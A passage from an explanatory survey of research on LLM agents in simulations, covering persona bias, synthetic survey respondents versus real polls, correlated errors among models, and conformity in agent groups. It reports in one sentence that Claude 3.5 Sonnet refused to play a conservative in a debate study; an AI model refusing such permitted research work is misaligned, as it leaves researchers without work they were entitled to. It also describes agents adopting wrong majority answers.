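Personas also affect how agents treat one another. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) had pairs of agents discuss science questions or argue about issues such as whether police officers should wear body cameras. They kept the opening arguments the same and changed only the persona. On average, the most trusted persona persuaded the other agent 6.7 percentage points more often than the least trusted one.

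The direction was not the one that most people would expect, because agents were less willing to agree with men and White people. Li, Liu and Feng compare this to public distrust of elites. Their own baseline suggests another reading. These are the rates at which one agent changed its mind in the arguments about claims:

| Persona of the persuading agent | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
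| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |

A White persona was only slightly less persuasive than no persona, while personas of every other race were more persuasive. The models seem to have given extra weight to minority speakers more than they gave less weight to White ones. Post-training meant to prevent prejudice might cause this, but nobody has tested that. It is still prejudice by the definition used here, because the arguments were the same and only the speaker's group changed.

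### Agents that favour their own group

Li, Liu and Feng also found that agents agreed more readily with others who had the same persona. When agents argued about claims, agreement between matching personas was about 6 points above the average for all pairs. On the science questions, which had right answers, it was only about 1 point above.

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such favouritism can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. After answering a question correctly, the agent was given wrong answers by two others, one with a similar persona and one with a very different persona. It adopted the similar agent's wrong answer more often. This preference grew as the personas became more alike and almost vanished when the researchers hid the personas. Some of the preference may be reasonable, because the personas include occupations, and a simulated nurse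 has reason to trust another nurse on a medical question.

Meaningless groups avoid this problem. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a classic psychology experiment, splitting 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while column 4 gave the first 15 and the second 9. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice was close to column 7. When the first came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average was 4.17. In two other versions, where favouring the first recipient took a different number of points from the second, it was 4.67 and 2.84.

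The favouritism disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was human. The researchers suggest that models absorb favouritism from human data and also learn a norm that restrains it towards people. They didn't trace either tendency to the data, and they tested only one small model in an artificial setting.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the task. Wang and colleagues' agents lost nothing by giving points away, and their instructions told them so. Chen ran a similar game with 15 OpenAI models and 3 Claude models, once under that rule and once with the option to keep the points. Favouritism is the number of points, out of 10, that an agent gives to a member of its own group minus the number it gives to an outsider. In the 12 OpenAI models that showed a clear preference when they had nothing to lose, the median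 effect of a group label fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep the points.

What the agents had seen their group do mattered more. Chen wrote histories of ten earlier rounds in which each group favoured itself, or in which the agent's own group favoured the other side, and then let the agent decide:

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | After groups favoured themselves | After own group favoured the other |
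|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7 | 1.5 | 5.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

All 18 models gave more to the other group once they had seen their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed loyalty and copy the behaviour around them. Rewording the instructions changed the size of the effect by about 2 points either way, and one rewording removed the effect of earlier rounds in some smaller models. The change of direction after the reversed history held under both wordings Chen tried.

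GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in the study, showed almost no favouritism towards their own group when given only a group label. When Astra and Sonnet 5.5 played the ten rounds themselves, they split the points evenly from the start, so they never saw any favouritism to copy. But both would copy it if they entered a population that already favoured its own group. Opus 5.5 mostly would not, and it copied generosity towards the other group far more readily than favouritism towards its own, which suggests that something in its training discourages taking sides.

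## Agents that stand in for groups of people

Pollsters, companies and social scientists use personas to estimate what real groups think. If the personas make stereotyped choices, as GPT-4o's did in the flood and protest scenarios, a researcher with no other evidence will report the stereotype as the group's opinion.

### How a simulated survey works

Each persona in a silicon sample is a short profile, such as "You are a 52-year-old Hispanic woman from Texas who usually votes Republican". The model chooses one answer option for each profile, and a program counts the answers. Many researchers copy the profiles from real survey respondents, so every agent has a human counterpart.

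*Synthetic respondents* traces the term "silicon sampling" to work by Argyle and colleagues in 2023 and distinguishes two uses of the method. Group simulation tries to reproduce the range of answers in a group, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45, without requiring any single agent to match a real person. A "digital twin" imitates one particular person, using that person's earlier answers or demographic details.

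An agent can be good at predicting what individuals think but bad at reproducing the spread of opinion in their group, or the reverse. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who fit a certain profile favour a policy and 40 per cent oppose it. A model that always answers "favour" will be right about individuals 60 per cent of the time, while a model that answers at random in the proportions 60 to 40 will be right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the second model reproduces the group's split of opinion, whereas the first makes the group look unanimous.

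Simulated survey respondents are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine-learning researcher published by AM 920 The Answer, reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes the business of simulating respondents as booming. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems that predict human behaviour, and the survey company Qualtrics began letting clients combine simulated and human respondents. FiftyPlusOne, which combines polls to estimate public opinion, leaves out simulated polls.

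### The right average with the wrong spread

A simulated survey can get the average answer wrong, show too little variety within a group, or exaggerate the differences between groups. Checking only the average will miss the other two errors.

Suppose ten people and ten agents rate a policy from 0 to 10. The variance is the average squared distance from the average rating.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance | Ratings of 8 or more |
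|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Agents | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |

If agents standing in for a group match its average opinion of a policy but all answer close to that average, a newspaper could still use them to report the average correctly, but a campaign looking for the policy's keen supporters would wrongly conclude that there were none.

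The error also matters to anyone who uses agents to plan an experiment on people. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people needed in each group = 16 × variance ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference of half a point, the human variance calls for 384 people in each group and the agents' variance for 13. An experiment with 13 people in each group would miss a real difference of that size more than nine times in ten.

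Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had an early version of ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, but the individual ratings varied less than people's. The links between respondents' characteristics and their ratings also often differed from those in the human data, and political scientists usually care more about these links than about the averages.

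Differences between groups add a complication, because two errors can cancel out. The total variance of a set of answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the group averages

Take a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0:

| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Everyone, yes | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
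|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 |
| Agents that exaggerate the gap | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Agents that shrink the gap | 52% | 48% | 50% | 0.2496 | 0.0004 |

The overall figure and the total variance, 0.25, are correct in all three rows. Only the group figures show that one set of agents is split into two opposing camps, while group membership hardly matters in the other.

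### Comparisons with real polls

The Pew Research Center published its own test of simulated survey respondents in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. This is the pattern in the second row of the table, where agents agree too much within each group and differ too much between groups.

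Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people, put questions from pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 American adults and had a language model predict each person's answers from their demographic traits. On the value of a degree, people split 20, 43, 23, 10 and 5 per cent among five answers, while every simulated respondent gave the same answer, according to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* The effective number of answers was therefore about 4 among people and 1 among agents. Even if the model had chosen the most popular answer, it would have been wrong about more than half the respondents.

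Agents with different profiles can still give the same answer if they always choose the most likely one. If "fairly valuable" is the most likely answer for a young graduate and also, by a smaller margin, for a retired plumber, both agents will give it.

Verasight's first study measured errors in the averages. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that the models' estimates of approval of Donald Trump and voting intention were off by 4 to 23 percentage points. Across the main demographic groups, the average error was about 8 points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 per cent of people did. Futurism reports that, in one of the largest errors, GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. Most Black Americans do disapprove of Trump, so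 the model exaggerated a real difference.

A later Verasight study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments that copied industry methods and found the opposite pattern. The overall error was 6.6 points, but the errors within political parties were 10 to 14 points (third row of the table), because the simulated answers pulled each party towards an even split. The overall error was smaller because the errors for the two parties partly cancel out when a pollster combines them.

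Pew's twins and Verasight's may have had to answer in different ways. An agent that must choose one option will tend to choose the most likely one, which pushes a group towards unanimity. A method that blends the answers of several models, one of the approaches Morris and colleagues tried, may pull groups towards the middle. Neither report establishes whether this explains their conflicting results, but the conflict means that a pollster can't correct simulated surveys with a standard adjustment, such as halving every difference between groups, because the adjustment that helps one system would make another worse.

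Simulated polls should be judged against real polls, which also have errors. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared both with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two main candidates was 8.3 points for simulated data and 6.4 points for averages of real polls, measured as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. Fourteen races are too few to say how much of that 1.9-point gap was luck. Elections are also an easy case for a language model in one respect, because its training data includes a great deal about how each state voted before.

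Verasight benefits commercially if simulated respondents fail, and Pew has built its reputation on interviewing people. But Bisbee and colleagues, who had no product to defend, also found too little variety, as did Li, Shirado and Das when they had personas make decisions. There is therefore good evidence that the errors exist, though the estimates of their exact size come mostly from Verasight.

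### A game where the spread decides the outcome

The 11–20 money request game shows how a lack of variety can lead a researcher to give the wrong advice. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. In Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment, published in 2012, 6 per cent of people asked for 20, 12 per cent for 19, 30 per cent for 18 and 32 per cent for 17.

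Against these people, a player who requests 17 earns 17 plus a 30 per cent chance of the bonus, or 23 on average. A player who requests 18 averages only 20.4. Suppose a researcher simulates the game with agents that all request 19. The best request against them is 18, which earns 38 every time, so the researcher would recommend 18. Anyone who followed that advice against real people would earn less on average than by requesting 17.

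In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2025), Gao and colleagues gave this game to many language models. Nearly every method they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of people's requests. The reasons for failure varied and were hard to predict, and they included the language of the prompt and the role the model was given. The models are now old, and a newer one may well reason better about the game, but that would not necessarily make it a better simulation, because it would also have to reproduce the requests of people who reason badly.

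### Professionals in books and in chatrooms

Most of these comparisons show that agents differ from people, but not where the difference comes from. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for a source in the text that models learn from. They had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families invent people with social roles, then hold chatroom conversations in those roles. They compared the share of invented people in each occupation with estimates for the world's workforce. They also counted how often occupations appear in Google Books, which stood in for the models' training text.

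| Occupations | World workforce | Invented people, by model | Mentions in Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6–62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7–6.4% | 1.7% |

Farm workers and workers in "elementary" jobs, the official term for jobs such as cleaning and labouring, make up two fifths of the world's workforce but almost none of the simulated society. Bian and colleagues call this a social role bias and conclude that the models inherit it from their training text.

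The models exaggerate the share of professionals up to sixfold relative to the workforce, but even the most extreme model exceeds the share in books by only ten percentage points. No model generates a larger share of managers than books mention. On this evidence, the models inherited the bias without amplifying it much, since the exaggeration was already present in what people chose to write about.

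But books are only part of a model's training data, and most of the rest comes from web pages. Bian and colleagues did not train a model on text with a different mix of jobs, so they have shown a resemblance but not that the training text caused it. The world's workforce may also be the wrong baseline. The task was to imagine people in a chatroom, and someone in London or Chicago given the same task would probably think of a teacher before a subsistence farmer. A matched baseline would be the characters people invent when given the same instructions.

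Successive messages in the agents' conversations were also more similar in meaning than those in human conversations, and their tone was more positive. The words that came up first influenced the conversation for longer. When one agent mentioned a park, the others talked about picnics and relaxing there and did not suggest anywhere else. Two models that reason before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, stuck to the opening topic less than the other models did.

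Bian and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with two collections of human chats, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. The match is loose, because some of the simulated conversations were on debate topics and the human chats were not debates. The simulated conversations on debate topics had the highest similarity of all, while those on topics taken from TopicalChat were the least repetitive, so the choice of topic accounts for some of the gap between the simulated and human conversations.

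Bian and colleagues trace the tone to a different stage of training. In two collections of preference judgements, PRISM and UltraFeedback, they found that the favoured responses tended to be more positive and more repetitive in meaning. If they are right, the skew in jobs comes mainly from pretraining, and the cheerful tone comes at least partly from post-training. A researcher can easily correct the skew by taking jobs from a census instead of letting the model invent them. The tone is harder to correct, because a farm labourer added this way will still sound as agreeable as the managers.

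Roles written by people helped a little. Agents with roles from PersonaChat repeated one another less than agents with invented roles, but they often repeated themselves more, perhaps because a fixed description gave each agent a few facts to return to.

### Questions and groups with little text behind them

Simulated surveys are a good test of general behaviour. An agent that passes should be about as accurate on new questions as on familiar ones, and for small groups as for large ones.

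The accuracy of agents that stand in for groups of people varies widely between questions. THESEUS, a system in the digital-twin experiments by Morris and colleagues, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports a similar gap, with errors of about 4 points on Trump's approval and 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration. Using GPT-5 or giving the agents more detailed profiles did not reliably improve the results.

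Newspapers print the president's approval rating every week, often with a breakdown by party, age and race. A model that has learned these published polls could get the figure nearly right without being able to infer what a person with a given profile would think. Accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a simulation works. Polls also already answer these questions, so a simulation isn't needed for them.

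A simulation's accuracy is harder to judge for small groups. In Verasight's first study, the error reached 30 points for one of the smallest groups, but some of that may come from the human poll, which also measures small groups badly. If a survey includes 30 members of a group that is evenly split, the standard error of its estimate is about 9 points, so an error of 15 points could arise even if the simulation were perfect. With 200 members, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and chance could not plausibly explain a 15-point error.

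Accuracy also falls for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, such as Black Republicans. A model's training data includes a lot about how Black Americans vote and a lot about how Republicans vote, and these patterns suggest opposite answers for a Black Republican. Changing only the order in which the prompt lists a person's characteristics can move the overall result of a simulated poll by ten points or more, even though the order has no bearing on anyone's opinions.

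Republicans as a whole are a different case, because there are too many of them for a shortage of people to explain the errors. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods there, says many studies have found AI worse at representing Republican views than Democratic ones. Conservative views may be underrepresented in the training text, or post-training may have moved the models away from them. Models may also have learned about Republicans largely from what other people write about them, which would help explain caricatures such as GPT-4o's conservative personas, nearly all of whom chose to be plumbers. Giving the same survey to base models and the assistants built from them would help separate these explanations.

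*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) tested a language model with questions from international surveys. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When it was told to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make the answers most similar to those of its speakers. A prompt can therefore move an agent away from its American default, but it can't supply knowledge that was missing from the training text.

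### Whether researchers should use them anyway

Researchers disagree about how much these errors should restrict the method. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. They think researchers can solve the problems of low variety, errors about particular groups and poor accuracy in unfamiliar situations.

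Zengqing Wu and colleagues took a stricter position the same year in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. They argue that models drift towards an "average persona" and so vary too little to simulate complex social dynamics. They consider simulations most valuable when the researcher is studying collective patterns rather than individual lives, the agents match the averages of a real population, and the researcher can validate the result in some way.

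Both papers accept that current agents vary too little. They disagree about what researchers may do in the meantime, especially whether a simulation can be useful before there is human data to check it against. Exploratory work by its nature comes before that data. If a study of people follows, a false lead from a simulation wastes only the effort of testing it. But a simulation can also fail to suggest something true. For example, if nearly all the agents rate a policy at 5, the results will not prompt anyone to look for the people who rate it at 9.

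"Pilot study" also covers several different tasks. Agents may be quite good at showing that a question is ambiguous or that two answer options overlap, which depends on understanding the wording. They are bad at estimating how many people an experiment needs, as the calculation with 384 and 13 shows, because that depends on the variance. Anthis and colleagues therefore have a much stronger case for using agents to check the wording than to estimate the sample size.

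The stricter position also has a gap, because agents can match a population's averages and still get a collective pattern wrong. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how this can happen. In a group of 100 people, each person will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 take part. The average threshold is 49.5. If half the people had a threshold of 49 and half had 50, the average would be the same but nobody would start. For questions like this, researchers have to compare the spread of the agents' behaviour with that of people before relying on the outcome.

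Digital twins are supposed to match particular people, not just groups. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they imitated. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests agents with full, summarised and purely demographic profiles, and includes an agent with no profile as a useful control. If that agent predicts a person's answers almost as well as the twin does, the twin captures little that is specific to that person.

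Pew Research Center objects to replacing poll respondents with AI, even if AI becomes better at imitating their answers, as Kennedy expects it may. Kennedy argues that polls exist to give the public a voice, including about hardships that leaders have not noticed. A model can only estimate what people would say from what others have already written.

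## Independence among agents

A poll of 1,000 people is informative because most of them formed their opinions separately. If one person misreads a question, the others will not necessarily do the same, but 1,000 agents running on the same model may all misread it in the same way.

Agents can lose their independence because they learned from similar data and picked up the same mistakes, or because one agent reads what another has written and adopts its answer. Similarly, two doctors may prescribe the same wrong dose because they studied the same faulty textbook, or because one asked the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, calls these two causes the structural and dynamic pathways to a false consensus, respectively.

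A researcher can separate shared training bias from influence between agents by asking the agents the same questions before and after they exchange messages. Influence can't explain errors that match before the exchange. If the errors match more closely afterwards, influence is probably the reason, as long as agents who answer twice without exchanging messages don't change in the same way.

Agreement on a true answer is evidence of neither, since two separately designed calculators also agree on every sum. Shared errors are more informative.

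*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across more than 350 models, the figure was about 60 per cent on some benchmarks. If each question had four options and the three wrong ones were equally tempting, two models would agree by chance 33 per cent of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the right baseline is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

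When models made errors, those errors coincided more often if the models came from the same developer or were individually accurate. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the overlap between accurate models, which would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

The correlation between agents' errors, written ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, each agent's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

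variance of the average error = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent agents it would be σ² divided by their number. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent agents is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2.

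| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Adding agents averages out the errors that each makes alone, but not those they share. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a group of any size is therefore equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two agents, makes 1,000 agents equivalent to only about 91 independent ones.

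The formula also works for questions with right and wrong answers, if an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose each of 100 agents is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If they are independent and the questions are equally hard, the share of agents who are wrong will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 30 per cent, so the majority is almost always right. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the typical deviation is about 33 points, and most of the agents will be wrong on many questions.

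This is a different quantity from the effective number of answers, which measures variety and not independence.

### Measured correlations

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each test had 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and a model's answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of those people.

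| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of models, out of nine | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the first of the tests, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. Nine independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item, on average. The nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong, so the models were wrong about one time in 11 even when they all agreed.

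Models' errors can coincide simply because some items are harder than others. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of the original correlation had a cause other than difficulty. An item can still be hard for language models in a way that people don't notice, but models with a shared origin would be expected to have such blind spots in common.

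Kohli also gives an effective number for people on the same items, between 4.0 and 5.8. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer. If 70 of the 100 people misread a sentence, their misreading counts as correct and the calculation leaves out their shared error.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result on a commercial task, labelling products for online shops. Its 21 judges were language models in various configurations, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. By the formula, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.9 independent judges if all its members come from one family, and about 2.9 if each comes from a different family.

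The panel in *SynthAVE* was nevertheless more accurate than any of its members, unlike two of Kohli's three panels. Two or three independent opinions are better than one if the judges are about equally good. If one judge is clearly better than the rest, as on SNLI, the others can outvote it when it is right.

### Changing the persona or changing the model

In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt added less to the panel than a new family of models did. A persona is also part of the prompt, so changing it should do less for independence than changing the model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) compared the two in a simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They ran 43 personas from real Moltbook accounts on five models with 20 to 32 billion weights, rotating the models among the personas. They never told the agents which model any agent was running on,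 and they counted the comments each agent's posts received.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 94 per cent of the two- and three-model runs that included it, and on average 1.42 times its proportional share. The same persona got 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral-Small. The next table shows how much of the variation in comments per post the model and the persona each explained:

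| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that the model matters more as a network becomes more mixed. But all the four-model runs included both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small, the most and least popular models, while most runs with fewer models lacked at least one of them. So some of the increase may come from which models were in the network rather than how many there were.

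The model also affected the writing more than the persona did. A classifier identified the model behind a post 92 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. It identified the persona 33 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for guessing, so the personas were still clearly detectable. But when the researchers combined all the posts by one persona on one model, the most similar set of posts usually came from the same model playing a different persona. GLM-4, for example, tended to write "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures" whichever persona it was playing.

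These results concern popularity and style, so they can't show whether agents in a mixed population share fewer errors. The correlations of 0.53 and 0.34 are better evidence on that question. They suggest that mixing model families helps, but only as much as adding about one independent agent, however large the group.

### Agents that drift although they agree

Influence is harder to study than shared origin, because an agent that changes its opinion may be responding to the other agent's arguments or to its own model's leanings. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) removed the opposing arguments by putting two agents with the same strong opinion in a chatroom, where they exchanged 20 messages. For example, both agents might have instructions to strongly support government healthcare, or both to strongly oppose it. Since neither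 agent argues for the other side, unbiased agents should keep their original opinion.

The three researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of nine models, eight topics and two political sides, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play a conservative. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, classified the opinion in each message. Many agents, especially conservative ones, changed sides, and they did so more often as the conversation went on. NERDS (2026), the research group of one of the researchers, describes the changes as "often towards liberal positions". Questionnaires given to single models did not detect this bias.

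When two agents start with the same opinion, the first to drift can't have been persuaded by its partner. Its drift must come from the model, so it is an effect of the agents' shared origin, although it appears only in conversation. Influence begins when the second agent follows the first, which Coppolillo and colleagues measured separately.

Their procedure may also make the drift larger. After each message, the program rewrote the agent's instructions to match the opinion Llama 3, acting as a classifier, had assigned to it. If an agent conceded a minor point, or the classifier misread a sentence, the new instructions stated a weaker opinion and the next message could drift further. The classifier was fairly accurate, scoring 0.84 out of 1 against human labels, but occasional errors can add up over 20 messages. An agent whose instructions stay fixed might drift less.

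An older experiment gives stronger evidence that the drift comes from the model, because it tested the effect of changing the training data, which a comparison of finished models can't do. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) paired Republican agents with one another and found that they became more moderate, moving towards the model's own position. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to favour a different view, and the agents' behaviour shifted towards that view.

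People who talk only to like-minded people often become more extreme, so a simulation in which like-minded agents become more moderate shows the opposite of the human pattern. Not all simulations show this moderation. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of agents from the same party rarely became more extreme, but on some topics they did when a neutral agent joined them. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that could choose whom to talk to increasingly chose partners from their own political camp, until between 48.5 and 88.3 per cent of interactions were between agents with similar opinions.

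### Following the majority

Agents can also copy a majority without hearing any arguments. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 agents on the same model one of two opinions each, which we can call A and B. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which one it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. With nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the results fitted one formula:

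P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly the model tends to follow the majority. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve.

Take a model with β = 2 and h = 0.2. When the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent of them support B, it chooses A only 8 per cent of the time. Each new choice also changes what the next agent sees, and the group settles where

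m = tanh(β(m + h))

For these values, the equation has one stable solution with about 99 per cent support for A and another with about 94 per cent support for B. Identical agents can therefore end up in near-unanimous agreement on either opinion, depending on where they started, although each leans towards A. The second solution exists only if the leaning is weak enough. The limit comes from the point where the curve just touches the line, so that its slope is 1:

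largest h = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) ÷ β

With β = 2, this is about 0.27. If the model's bias towards A were stronger than that, a majority for B would eventually disappear.

For agents running on Gemma 3 27B, a large starting majority could change the group's final opinion on some questions but not on others. Groups evenly divided between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex always moved towards self-identification. When about 90 per cent of agents started out favouring biological sex, almost every group stayed with that view. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group ended up choosing renewables, whatever the starting split. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs behaved like the gender pair for Gemma, compared with 60 per cent for the Gemini model and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

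De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. The group kept the opinion those agents had imposed. The abstract describes "small numbers of adversarial agents", but the example in the paper used 35 of them against 50 ordinary agents. In the paper, "misaligned" means that a group's opinion goes against the model's own leaning, not that it is harmful.

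Following the majority is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the options. An earlier study from the same research group, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), used such decisions and found that more capable models coordinated in larger groups. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that the largest groups had 1,000 or more agents.

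A wrong answer to a factual question is a harder test. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), an agent saw the answers of seven others, and the researchers varied how many of the seven contradicted the wrong answer. These are the rates at which agents conformed to it:

| Others who contradicted the wrong answer | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
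| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In classic experiments on people, a single ally greatly weakens the pressure to conform. Small and medium models needed nearly a majority of allies for a similar effect. Large models, here those with at least 27 billion weights, rarely conformed even without an ally, and did so even less once they had one. Greater capability therefore seems to make agents follow a majority more when the choice is arbitrary and less when they can see that the majority is wrong. Political opinions fall between these two cases, and a model of the same size, Gemma 3 27B, was easily trapped when agents discussed them.

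Mixing different kinds of agents can weaken the tendency toward biased consensus. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that as conditions changed, this consensus appeared more gradually in mixed groups.

### A group preference from neutral agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that a group can develop a preference that its members do not show when tested alone. They had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and didn't know it belonged to a larger group. Every group still settled on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds per agent.

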